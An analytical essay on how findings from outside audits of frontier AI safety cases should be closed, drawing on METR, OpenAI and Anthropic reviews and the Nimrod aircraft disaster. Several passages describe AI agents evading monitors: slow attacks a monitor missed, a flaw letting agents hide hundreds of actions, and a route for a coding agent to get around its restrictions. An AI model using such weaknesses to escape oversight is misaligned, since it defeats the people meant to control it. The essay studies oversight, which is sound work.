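The updated review leaves out one significant issue and one minor issue. The significant issue was that Anthropic had counted the missing survey answer as a no, and METR suggested more accurate wording. The minor issue was that the report slightly overstated what the survey had ruled out. The survey question was about what the model could do with "modest" improvements to the software around it, but the report omitted "modest".

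Anthropic could fix both of these with a few words, but most of the seven issues that stayed in the updated review required a better survey or a new argument.

The updated review also gave Anthropic credit for a text that did not yet exist. The original review found a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence, and the updated one found none. A reader who opened only the updated version might conclude that the published risk report described the survey correctly. To guard against this, METR stated the assumption in a footnote, reprinted in an appendix both issues missing from the updated review, and recommended that people read the original. It also promised a further review if changes in Anthropic's public version affected METR's opinions.

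It is unclear whether Anthropic made the correction. On 13 May METR's page still described the revision as expected. In March, METR wrote on the page for the earlier review of the sabotage report that it expected Anthropic to make the public version match the text of 3 March, and that notice was still there in mid-July. Anthropic may have updated both reports without METR changing its pages. But a finding that depends on a promised edit should stay open until somebody compares the new text with the promise and records the date, which would take a few minutes for a miscounted answer and a missing word.

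Reviewing a planned revision lets the auditor comment before the developer makes it, and lets the developer publish its correction and the new review together. METR could keep these advantages by marking the two issues "correction promised" in the updated review rather than removing them.

### Disputes and accepted risks

In its March review of the sabotage report, METR at first objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks less often than earlier models. It dropped the issue after Anthropic explained the cause privately. During the 2025 pilot, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of misbehaviour by AI agents. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided against the test because the collection did not match what the monitors were meant to detect, so METR would probably have learned little.

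These exchanges worked because they concerned a particular point. Anthropic's public answer to the 2025 reviews was much more general. Bowman and colleagues largely agree with the reviews but do not endorse every concern in them. They think more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. That was sensible for a practice exercise about a model already in use, and they deserve credit for publishing both reviews alongside the report. But they do not specify which concerns they reject. METR could not reply to their statement, and a later reader cannot tell whether they rejected a concern after considering it or nobody had time to discuss it.

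A developer that disputes a finding should identify the finding, give its evidence and explain what would change its mind. OpenAI came closer to this with gpt-oss by giving reasons for each recommendation it did not adopt. If the auditor remains unconvinced, the record should show both positions, and somebody has to decide whether the system may run while the dispute is open.

Accepting a risk requires more than admitting that it exists. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models is "very low, but not fully negligible". They called their document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were not arguing that the company had achieved any predetermined level of risk. The document describes the risk, but the announcement does not say who accepts it or under what conditions that person would stop accepting it. The acceptance for the coding agent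 ends on 1 June, so someone has to look at the seven missed attacks again. Without an end date, the acceptance could easily carry over to a more capable agent that exploits the same weakness.

### How often companies respond in public

Published answers as detailed as OpenAI's on gpt-oss appear to be uncommon. In November 2026 the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examined how companies and governments had responded to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, most of which did not identify a specific hazard. The researchers classified 211 as adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under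 developers' own safety frameworks.

Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, which they define as a mitigation such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent).

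Companies may have responded to some of the 86 per cent of serious findings with no recorded mitigation. A developer may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent and note that system cards often mention evaluators only in general terms, so many responses may be missing from the public record. The definition also counts only mitigations, so the 154 would still include findings that a company showed to be wrong or whose risk it openly accepted. The study covers all kinds of evaluations, including academic work that no developer had agreed to answer, rather than reviews of safety cases in particular.

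The result does show how little an outsider can verify. Even if companies had quietly repaired half of the 154 faults, 77 serious findings would remain unmitigated, and the public could not tell which ones. Governments also made little use of the findings. The Belfer Center researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs, energy and transport.

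A mandatory written resolution would require the company to answer each finding. The record would then at least show whether the company thinks a finding is wrong or has not looked at it, which silence leaves unclear.

### When only the words change

The 2025 pilot is probably the best evidence for requiring written answers, because being asked for one led Anthropic to discover that it had misunderstood its own training. Written answers also let auditors correct their mistakes before publication. If the answers are public, other people can examine the exchange too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that detailed reports help readers judge whether a developer's proposed actions adequately address the concerns, and recommends opening both the findings and the response to outside scrutiny.

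Some written resolutions contain details that would help attackers or competitors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report to the company and to the body that oversees the auditors, so that this body can hold the company to any corrective action. The public would receive a shorter statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limitations. This protects secrets better than full publication, but it depends on an oversight body with the time and expertise to follow up.

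Disclosure alone doesn't prevent a developer from improving its document instead of its system. Editing takes less work than engineering, so a developer facing a release date will start with the findings it can close quickly. It need not be acting in bad faith, since its staff may sincerely regard a clearer argument as progress, which it sometimes is.

A true statement about a safeguard can also leave out a gap in its use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced classifiers in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. During those eleven months, an entry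 saying that the company had deployed the classifiers would have been accurate, and an auditor who tested them on ordinary traffic could have confirmed that they worked. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to ask for a list of every route to the model and check each one.

Each entry should therefore state separately what changed in the safety case and what changed in the system, with the version and date of each change. For the correction about single commands, the entry would read "text: claim narrowed, 4 March; system: no change". The entry for the extended monitor would name the machines that now run it and the person who tested them. A developer could still present an edit to the safety case as a repair to the system, but only by making a false entry.

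## Who should have authority to close a finding

Closing a finding involves deciding how to repair the fault, whether the repair works and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A written resolution can describe exactly what the developer changed without establishing whether the change is enough.

When the coding agent's monitor caught only 70 of 100 slow attacks, the company could have retrained it, shortened the agent's sessions or cut the agent off from sensitive files. The engineers who built the agent know best which of these would break something else. After the company retrained the monitor, anyone with enough access and skill could check whether it worked by attacking it again. The retrained monitor caught 93. A test can't settle whether the company should accept the seven misses, because that depends on what the agent can reach, what the company gains from using it and who would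 be hurt by a mistake.

The engineers under review should choose the repair, but they are poorly placed to judge their own work, and they don't answer for the company's risks. One proposal therefore divides the decisions so that nobody needs a general power to close findings. The engineers choose the repair, someone outside their team tests it, and a named executive who answers to the board accepts or refuses any remaining risk. The finding closes once the record contains a successful test and, if any risk remains, the executive's signed acceptance.

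### Four possible closers

The team under review, a separate internal body, the auditor or a regulator could make the whole decision alone. The table compares them for a fault like the slow attacks. Its speeds are rough estimates.

| Who closes | Information | Incentives | Speed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team under review | The most detailed, including the history of the code | Wants to use or release the model, and would have to admit that its repair had failed | Hours or days | Closes a repair that doesn't work |
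| Separate internal body | Wide access, but relies on the team to explain technical details | Less attached to the system, but shares the company's commercial interests | Days or weeks | Accepts a plausible explanation without a test |
| Auditor | Whatever the contract allows, and perhaps nothing after the visit ends | Gains a reputation by catching faults, but may want the developer's next contract | Weeks, or longer if it has to negotiate new access | Rejects a good repair for lack of evidence, or takes the developer's word |
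| Regulator | Whatever the company files and the law lets the regulator demand | No stake in the release, but gets more blame for a disaster than for a delay | Months | Checks documents instead of the system, or decides too late |

The team under review will often be right, and its mistakes can be honest. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic's staff to correct an answer about chain-of-thought training that they had evidently believed. A team that has just finished a repair is likely to be equally confident in it, and may have a release date to meet.

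A separate internal body can see nearly everything the team sees, if people talk to it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why employees may withhold information from reviewers, including fear of retaliation, high pay and doubt that speaking up will change anything. It also cites a study in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared a reward, as colleagues might when a release raises the value of the company. Outsiders have some advantage here, because employees may tell them about problems they haven't reported to senior management.

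To close a finding, an auditor must understand the monitor and patiently check that the promised change exists on every machine. Few organisations are good at both. Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research high for AI expertise and low for experience of compliance reviews. They rate the four biggest accounting firms the other way round. A joint team would have both skills, but they warn that joint work may make it less clear who is accountable and make deficiencies harder to fix.

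A regulator may be able to compel a repair where an auditor can only ask for one. The main weakness of giving a regulator authority to close findings is delay. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days. If a regulator took four months to decide on a finding, the company might well have already replaced the model.

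### The monitoring pilot at OpenAI

In OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research, the auditors left before anyone had tested the repairs. The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Both worked under escort on OpenAI's premises and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

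The researchers examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a potential way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around its restrictions and act with all its user's permissions.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. By then OpenAI had told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the patches.

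OpenAI was right to patch the weaknesses without waiting for outsiders to approve each change. But each patch should be recorded as "repair claimed, not verified", because on the public record only the company has judged whether the repairs work. Its statement also covers only production safeguards, so readers of the public account cannot tell whether any of the weaknesses lay elsewhere or, if so, what happened to them.

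To verify the patches, a tester would need to repeat the original attacks and also look for variants that work against the current version of the monitoring system. A patch may block one attack and leave a close variant open, and OpenAI was expanding the system while the researchers were there. METR and Redwood Research already know the weaknesses in detail, so they could probably do this faster than anyone else outside the company. OpenAI's November agreement with METR allows a broader test of monitoring if the two can agree on its scope, and these patches would be a good place to start.

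### Twenty claimed fixes

An invented example shows how much a retest might achieve. A developer reports that it has fixed 20 findings, but 5 of the fixes don't work. A tester outside the team then retests all 20. The retest catches 80 per cent of the failed fixes and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. On average, the results are:

| | Closed on the developer's word | Closed after the retest |
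|---|---|---|
| Good fixes closed | 15 | 13.5 |
| Failed fixes closed | 5 | 1 |
| Good fixes left open | 0 | 1.5 |
| Failed fixes left open | 0 | 4 |
| Share of closures that are false | 25% | 7% |

The retest closes 14.5 findings, 1 of them falsely, and leaves 5.5 open, more than a quarter of them through no fault of the developer. A developer that complains that the auditor is too strict will therefore sometimes be right, and it needs a way to challenge a failed retest with evidence.

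The retest prevents four false closures and needlessly delays 1.5 good fixes. Ignoring the resources the retest itself takes, it is worthwhile unless a needless delay does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false closure. The false closure is surely worse when the finding is that a monitor misses slow attacks, but a misprint doesn't need a formal retest.

The value of a retest also depends on how many of the developer's fixes work. If only 1 of the 20 fixes had failed, the same retest would on average catch 0.8 failed fixes and reject 1.9 good ones. It would then be worthwhile only if a false closure did at least 2.4 times as much harm as a needless delay. An auditor could reasonably retest every critical finding and a random sample of the minor ones, then expand the sample if many of those fixes fail.

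A developer could also get a failed fix past the retest by resubmitting it unchanged. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing, the fix has a 49 per cent chance of passing within three attempts. Every failed retest should therefore stay on the record, and the tester should ask what has changed before running another.

This arithmetic is the same whether the tester works inside or outside the company. A security department that had no part in the repair might do as well as an outside auditor, and it would still have access after the auditor had left. But the tester also decides how hard to look, and someone whose bonus depends on the release may choose an easier test. A retest that caught only 20 per cent of failures would leave four false closures, and its written record might look just as thorough.

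### Closure rules in other fields

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators. It can't order anybody to follow them, but it decides how to classify each response. A recommendation stays open while the recipient carries out an acceptable plan. The board may close it once the recipient has taken acceptable action or persuaded the board that the recommendation was mistaken. If the recipient refuses and the board sees no point in pressing further, the board can close the recommendation as "unacceptable action".

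The last category, closed with unacceptable action, would be useful for AI audits because it lets the auditor stop pursuing a finding without implying that the developer has fixed anything. A developer could still say that all 20 of its findings were closed, but anyone could check the labels to see how many were closed with unacceptable action. The auditor would be responsible only for the label, and closing the finding would not relieve the developer of responsibility for what it did.

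Certification bodies have a stricter rule because they can withhold a certificate that the company wants. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for information security management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs the bodies that certify management systems, and it divides nonconformities, or failures to meet a requirement, into major and minor ones. Before issuing a first certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity, but it may accept a plan for correcting a minor one. If it can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months, it must repeat the main stage of the audit.

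ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires someone who took no part in the audit to make the certification decision, so the person reviewing the evidence has no findings of their own to defend. A small AI evaluator could follow this rule with little extra work by having a second researcher approve each closure. The rest of the standard is harder to copy, because certifiers check a company against written requirements, and nobody has written one that specifies how many slow attacks a monitor must catch.

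When inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, criticise an audit firm's quality controls, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 keeps those criticisms out of the public report. If the firm doesn't address them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months, the board publishes them. The threat of publication gives the firm a strong incentive to fix the problems, and the board decides whether it has done enough.

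A similar rule could settle some disputes over redaction in AI audits. A developer could fairly keep a weakness confidential while repairing it, but the auditor could publish a general description if nobody had verified the repair by the deadline. Twelve months would be far too long, as a company might release three more models in that time. The public would also never hear about faults repaired on time, although a pattern of such faults might reveal something about the developer.

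In all these fields, an outsider has the last word on whether a repair is adequate, not the organisation that has to make it. The rules don't put the outsider in charge of the repair, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 even forbids auditors from suggesting a solution.

### Objections to closure by the auditor

Dividing the decisions answers only some of the objections to letting auditors close findings. One objection is that the auditor would take over the developer's responsibility. If the coding agent later did serious damage, the company could point out that an outside expert had closed the finding, and the auditor would then be answering for a system it did not build or run.

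The wording of the closure can limit this danger. An auditor who signs "resolved" appears to vouch for the agent, but the auditor can instead sign a statement of the test result, such as "On 12 March, version 3 of the monitor caught 93 of 100 slow attacks that its makers had never seen." The auditor then vouches only for that result, and the executive who lets the agent run because of it has to answer for that decision.

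Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a more fundamental objection to schemes in which a company must halt development until auditors' concerns are addressed. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgements. With strong pressure to continue, he expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

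Westover's argument is weaker for faults in a safeguard than for gaps in a safety case's reasoning. An auditor can retest a monitor and interpret the result without a theory of safe AI. But the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found that its tests only weakly supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth, and no simple retest could close that gap. Google DeepMind could write a better argument, and the reviewers could still reasonably disagree. Such findings should end more often as recorded disputes or accepted risks than as repairs. If auditors feel obliged to close them anyway, Westover's prediction will probably come true.

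Auditors may also judge their own advice. Suppose a developer follows METR's recommendation to use several different models to check suspicious actions, and METR then tests the new arrangement. METR has a reason to find that the arrangement works, and it may overlook the same weakness it missed when it made the recommendation. The ISO rule against suggesting solutions would prevent this, but developers would lose valuable advice. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss led OpenAI to correct a faulty test, and few people outside the developers understand these systems well enough to give such advice.

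An auditor can reduce the conflict by specifying the result it wants and leaving the design to the developer. For example, it could ask for a monitor that catches at least 95 of 100 unfamiliar slow attacks. If the auditor suggests a design, another organisation should test it, or at least staff who had no part in the advice. Homewood and colleagues go further and suggest choosing reviewers who don't sell the company other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. With so few qualified evaluators, a developer might struggle to follow that advice for every finding.

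The objection about delay is easier to answer, because a developer can install a repair before anyone closes the finding. If an engineer discovers on a Friday evening that the monitor is off, she should switch it on at once, and the auditor can check it on Monday. Only decisions that rely on the repair, such as giving the agent access to more machines, have to wait for the auditor.

Auditors can still delay closure by retesting slowly. METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each to the OpenAI pilot, so neither could have verified dozens of patches quickly. The contract should set a deadline for each retest and name a substitute tester. If the auditor and the substitute both miss the deadline, an executive could accept the risk for a few weeks, with an end date on the record. The finding would stay open, and everyone could see that the company was relying on an unverified repair.

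### Who resolves an objection at OpenAI

If the developer is to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, it matters who makes that decision and who can object. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

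1. The company prepares a safety case for the run, covering alignment, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone other than its author writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.

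Requiring a dissent report is valuable because it gives somebody the job of disagreeing and obliges the training team to answer. The report's independence depends on who writes it, but the Chinese phrase for the writer in 卜's account could mean another member of the same team or a member of a different one. A close colleague who will soon need the team's help may write a gentler dissent than a stranger would.

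The account does not specify who decides whether the team's response has resolved the dissent. The three leaders decide whether the run may go ahead, but if none of them uses the veto, they may have thought the dissent was wrong, considered the response adequate or accepted the risk. The next team to rely on the safety case needs to know which. OpenAI could fix this by having the dissenter state whether each objection still stands and having the leaders sign for any that do.

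Three vetoes also protect less than they appear to if all three leaders rely on the same safety case and the same dissent. Zvi Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that it is not concentrated at one level of management.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese report on the guidelines, also describes the vetoes. It adds that the senior leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews. Such leaders have a reason to take objections seriously before they approve a run, but afterwards they may be reluctant to admit that the safety case was wrong.

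According to 卜, the guidelines also require OpenAI to open safety cases to internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and to give auditors enough access to check them. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to activate its plan for pausing every affected run. An auditor's finding can therefore lead to a pause even though the auditor has no veto, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide that the problem is serious enough. The account describes no role for the auditor in deciding when a paused run may resume.

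The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these rules apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, and overseen by the board's committee.

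The word "may" leaves it unclear when the group must be involved. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is more definite about the group's role in deployment safeguards. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. Leadership can therefore overrule its own experts. That is defensible if the remaining risk is leadership's to accept and the board hears about the disagreement before the release.

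The procedure also depends on people being willing to write an unwelcome dissent. Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's safety cases programme, was one of three researchers the company fired in the autumn of 2026. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI stood by its reasons for the dismissals but said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. But if employees are unsure which disagreements are safe to voice, some will write milder dissents, and the leaders with vetoes won't know what was left out.

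### Internal audit and accepted risk

A company's internal audit department reports to the board instead of the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues propose that frontier developers set up such a department and give it wide access to internal information. A chief audit executive would lead the work and might bring in outside specialists for technical questions.

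Such a department could follow a finding after the outside auditor had left. Gomez and colleagues think traditional computer systems and security auditing skills transfer well to the systems around a model, such as access controls and monitoring. An internal auditor wouldn't need to be an expert in machine learning to check that the coding agent's monitor ran on every machine, but designing new slow attacks would require a specialist.

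Gomez and colleagues also compare how quickly audit results become outdated. Results about a model become outdated fastest, because attack techniques and the model itself keep changing. Results about the surrounding systems last longer, and those about governance last longest. Closures should therefore expire at different rates. The claim that a monitor catches 93 of 100 slow attacks may need another test after the next model update, whereas a check on who can override a release decision might hold until the company reorganises.

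The professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors do not give internal auditors the authority to accept a risk. A chief audit executive who believes that management has accepted too much risk must discuss it with senior management and, if that does not resolve the matter, take it to the board. The standards do not make the chief audit executive responsible for resolving the risk.

This is a good model for the coding agent. The head of security may accept the seven missed attacks until 1 June, but an auditor who thinks this reckless can take the matter to directors who did not make the decision. The AI Evaluator Forum proposes that outside evaluators communicate directly with company boards, which would give them the same route.

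Internal auditors still work for the company. An in-house team is less likely to expose secrets than an outside firm, but Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that its independence is a greater concern. They also cite earlier research on how hard it is to preserve independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Having internal auditors report to the board achieves little if the board defers to the chief executive. For critical findings, an outside tester should therefore confirm the repair even if internal audit has passed it.

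### Whether work stops while a finding is open

A developer may not care who closes a finding if it can carry on regardless. Homewood and colleagues set out three options for a company that has broken its own safety framework:

- The company delays nothing.
- It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.
- It delays certain actions until it complies in all areas.

The minimal proposal involves no delay. A more ambitious one would delay certain actions until the company complied in a few key areas, and the most comprehensive one would also require compliance only in key areas. None of the suggested packages requires compliance in all areas, although that is listed as an option.

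That seems right for safety cases as well. If every open finding could hold up a release, a misprint would cause as much delay as a broken monitor, and the developer would have a strong reason to press auditors to close findings early. But the developer should decide which areas are key before the audit. If it waits until it has seen the findings, it can leave out any area with inconvenient findings.

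Homewood and colleagues are concerned with compliance, which is narrower than safety. A developer might meet every commitment in its framework and still have a safety case that fails because the framework doesn't cover slow attacks. For a safety case, the findings that should stop work are those that could defeat the top claim if the repair failed.

Open findings may also create legal risk for a company. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review showing that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately may help to establish negligence. This is a good reason to repair the fault, but it could also tempt a company to close the finding without repairing it. If an outsider has to test the repair first, the company can't close the finding just by editing the record.

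Until that test is done, engineers could keep using the coding agent on code that can do little damage, as long as they review everything it writes and the safety case covers this restricted use. The agent should not get access to the company's most sensitive systems until someone outside the team has attacked the retrained monitor and the head of security has accepted in writing the risk from whatever the monitor still misses.

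## How the Nimrod aircraft's safety case passed with hazards unresolved

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in flight. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft in service since 1969, had a completed safety case. The case listed the hazard behind the fire, and the Ministry of Defence had graded that hazard "Tolerable".

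Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for two years at the defence secretary's request. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he criticised ten people by name: five from the ministry, three from the manufacturer and two from the company that was supposed to give independent advice.

### Who wrote, accepted and checked the case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's case ran from 2001 to 2005, according to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's Review. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry group that supported the fleet, commissioned and accepted this work, then carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.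 Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of the safety case at £400,000.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described the case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. That simplification leaves out the important fact that the ministry's own team gave the fatal hazard its final grade.

The danger came from ducts that carried air at about 400 degrees close to the fuel system. Hawker Siddeley fitted the first of these ducts in about 1969. British Aerospace added another in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. BAE Systems, the successor to both companies, was therefore assessing its own past design decisions.

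When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, at least 40 per cent of the hazards still needed work. It had left 40 per cent "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups.

### Hazard H73 from identification to sign-off

BAE Systems gave the fire hazard from the hot-air ducts the number H73. The hazard then got past every check that should have stopped it:

1. BAE Systems identified H73 but did not assess it properly. It left the hazard both "Open" and "Unclassified", so the assessment itself was the first check to fail.
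2. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. For many of these, its reports offered only a vague recommendation of further work.
3. The project team did not read the reports carefully or otherwise check them. It signed off the work anyway.
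4. QinetiQ sent somebody inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
5. The project team then graded the remaining hazards itself and called H73 "Tolerable". It had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, so no outsider was in a position to challenge the grade.
6. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was still unfinished, and Haddon-Cave thinks the rupture should have been a "wake up call". Nobody used it to correct the assessment of H73.

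The checks on the Nimrod were far from independent. The project team trusted BAE Systems, QinetiQ relied on what it heard at meetings, and most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A single mistaken belief could therefore make every check fail. If five people had checked hazard H73 independently, each with an even chance of missing the danger, all five would have missed it only about 3 per cent of the time.

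The fifth step was the most dangerous. Until then, anyone who read the hazard list could see that H73 needed attention. The new grade removed that warning, although the hot ducts were still just as close to the fuel.

### Competence, incentive and authority

Some of the failures were due to a lack of competence. BAE Systems' reports contained errors of fact, analysis and risk classification. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the head of the ministry's Nimrod air vehicle section handed the project "wholesale" to a civilian safety manager with too little experience to run it. The safety manager assessed hazards himself in a "slapdash" way and did not tell his superiors when he realised he had overlooked important issues.

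Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". One such question would have been how many hazards were still open, and anyone at the handover could have asked it without expertise in fuel systems.

People also had reasons not to question the safety case. According to The Independent, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems' chief airworthiness engineer hoped the project would improve his standing and bring the company new business. He cared about delivering an impressive set of reports on time. George Baber, who led the ministry's project team, seemed more interested in publicising the first safety review of an old aircraft than in whether it was accurate.

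Baber's superiors wanted savings. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, describes a goal of cutting the output costs of the ministry's logistics organisation by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets if they wanted to get ahead. The project team was also supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan and keeping old aircraft in service because their replacements were late. Haddon-Cave thinks these pressures partly explain the team's failures but do not excuse them.

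The failures of authority are harder to see, because the project team did have the power to accept the case. But it could also grade whatever BAE Systems had left unfinished, so it lacked the separation of decisions recommended in the previous section. QinetiQ never clarified what its role as independent adviser involved, and even an adviser with no conflict of interest needs to know what its signature means. QinetiQ's dependence on clients is covered in the next section, with other conflicts of interest.

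The Safety Management Offices Group's *Guidance for Integrated Project Teams*, dated 1 June 2004, dealt with contracts for independent safety auditors. It came too late for much of BAE Systems' work, but the project team could have used it before grading the remaining hazards.

The ministry had also removed people who might have intervened. Between 2000 and 2006 it abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a tier of senior officers above the project team's leader. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when that tier was removed.

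In July 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety had already warned that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* records that officials dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In AI audit terms, the ministry disputed a finding without investigating it. The inspectorate later disappeared in the reorganisations, so it could not raise the matter again.

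Training might have helped the safety manager grade H73 correctly, but it would not have given BAE Systems a reason to disclose unfinished work, or given QinetiQ the power to keep a hazard open over the project team's objection.

### What the companies disputed

BAE Systems' first response focused more on the accident than on the safety case. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]* quotes the company's statement that the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it.

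BAE Systems was right that the physical evidence was limited. Enemy forces in the area cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. He considered a leaking coupling possible and damage from a failed duct less likely. The coroner reached a different conclusion about the fuel, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot-air ducting ignited it. Uncertainty about where the fuel came from does not justify a handover that concealed unfinished work, and H73 was still open in 2004 regardless of what later caused the fire on XV230.

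News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, an archived press report, quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that BAE Systems had been "a company in denial" throughout his review. The Ministry of Defence apologised and accepted that it had failed in its duty. By then it had introduced more thorough inspections and stopped refuelling the Nimrod in the air, which removed what Haddon-Cave considered the most likely source of the fuel that caught fire. The ministry could have stopped the refuelling earlier if the safety case had identified the danger.

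According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber told the inquest that his team would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly if it had known then what it knew now. But Haddon-Cave says proper skill, care and attention would have revealed the danger at the time. The hazard was already on BAE Systems' list, which supports Haddon-Cave's view.

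Others think Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a critic's web page, argues that those he named had no right of reply. It also traces the decline to three successive cuts of 28 per cent in the direct airworthiness budget, starting in 1991, well before the 1998 defence review where Haddon-Cave's account begins. Such cuts would have left about 37 per cent of the original budget. If the critic is right, the officers in charge after 1998 inherited a weaker system than the Review suggests. That would be a good reason to judge them less harshly, but it would not explain why QinetiQ signed for reports it had not read.

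### Risk Cases and independent advice

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly, but to rename them "Risk Cases", because the old name encouraged authors to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways in which it might not be. He proposed defining a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", meaning as low as reasonably practicable. Each type of aircraft would have one concise Risk Case, backed by a single risk register and kept up throughout the aircraft's service. The regulator and the armed forces would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

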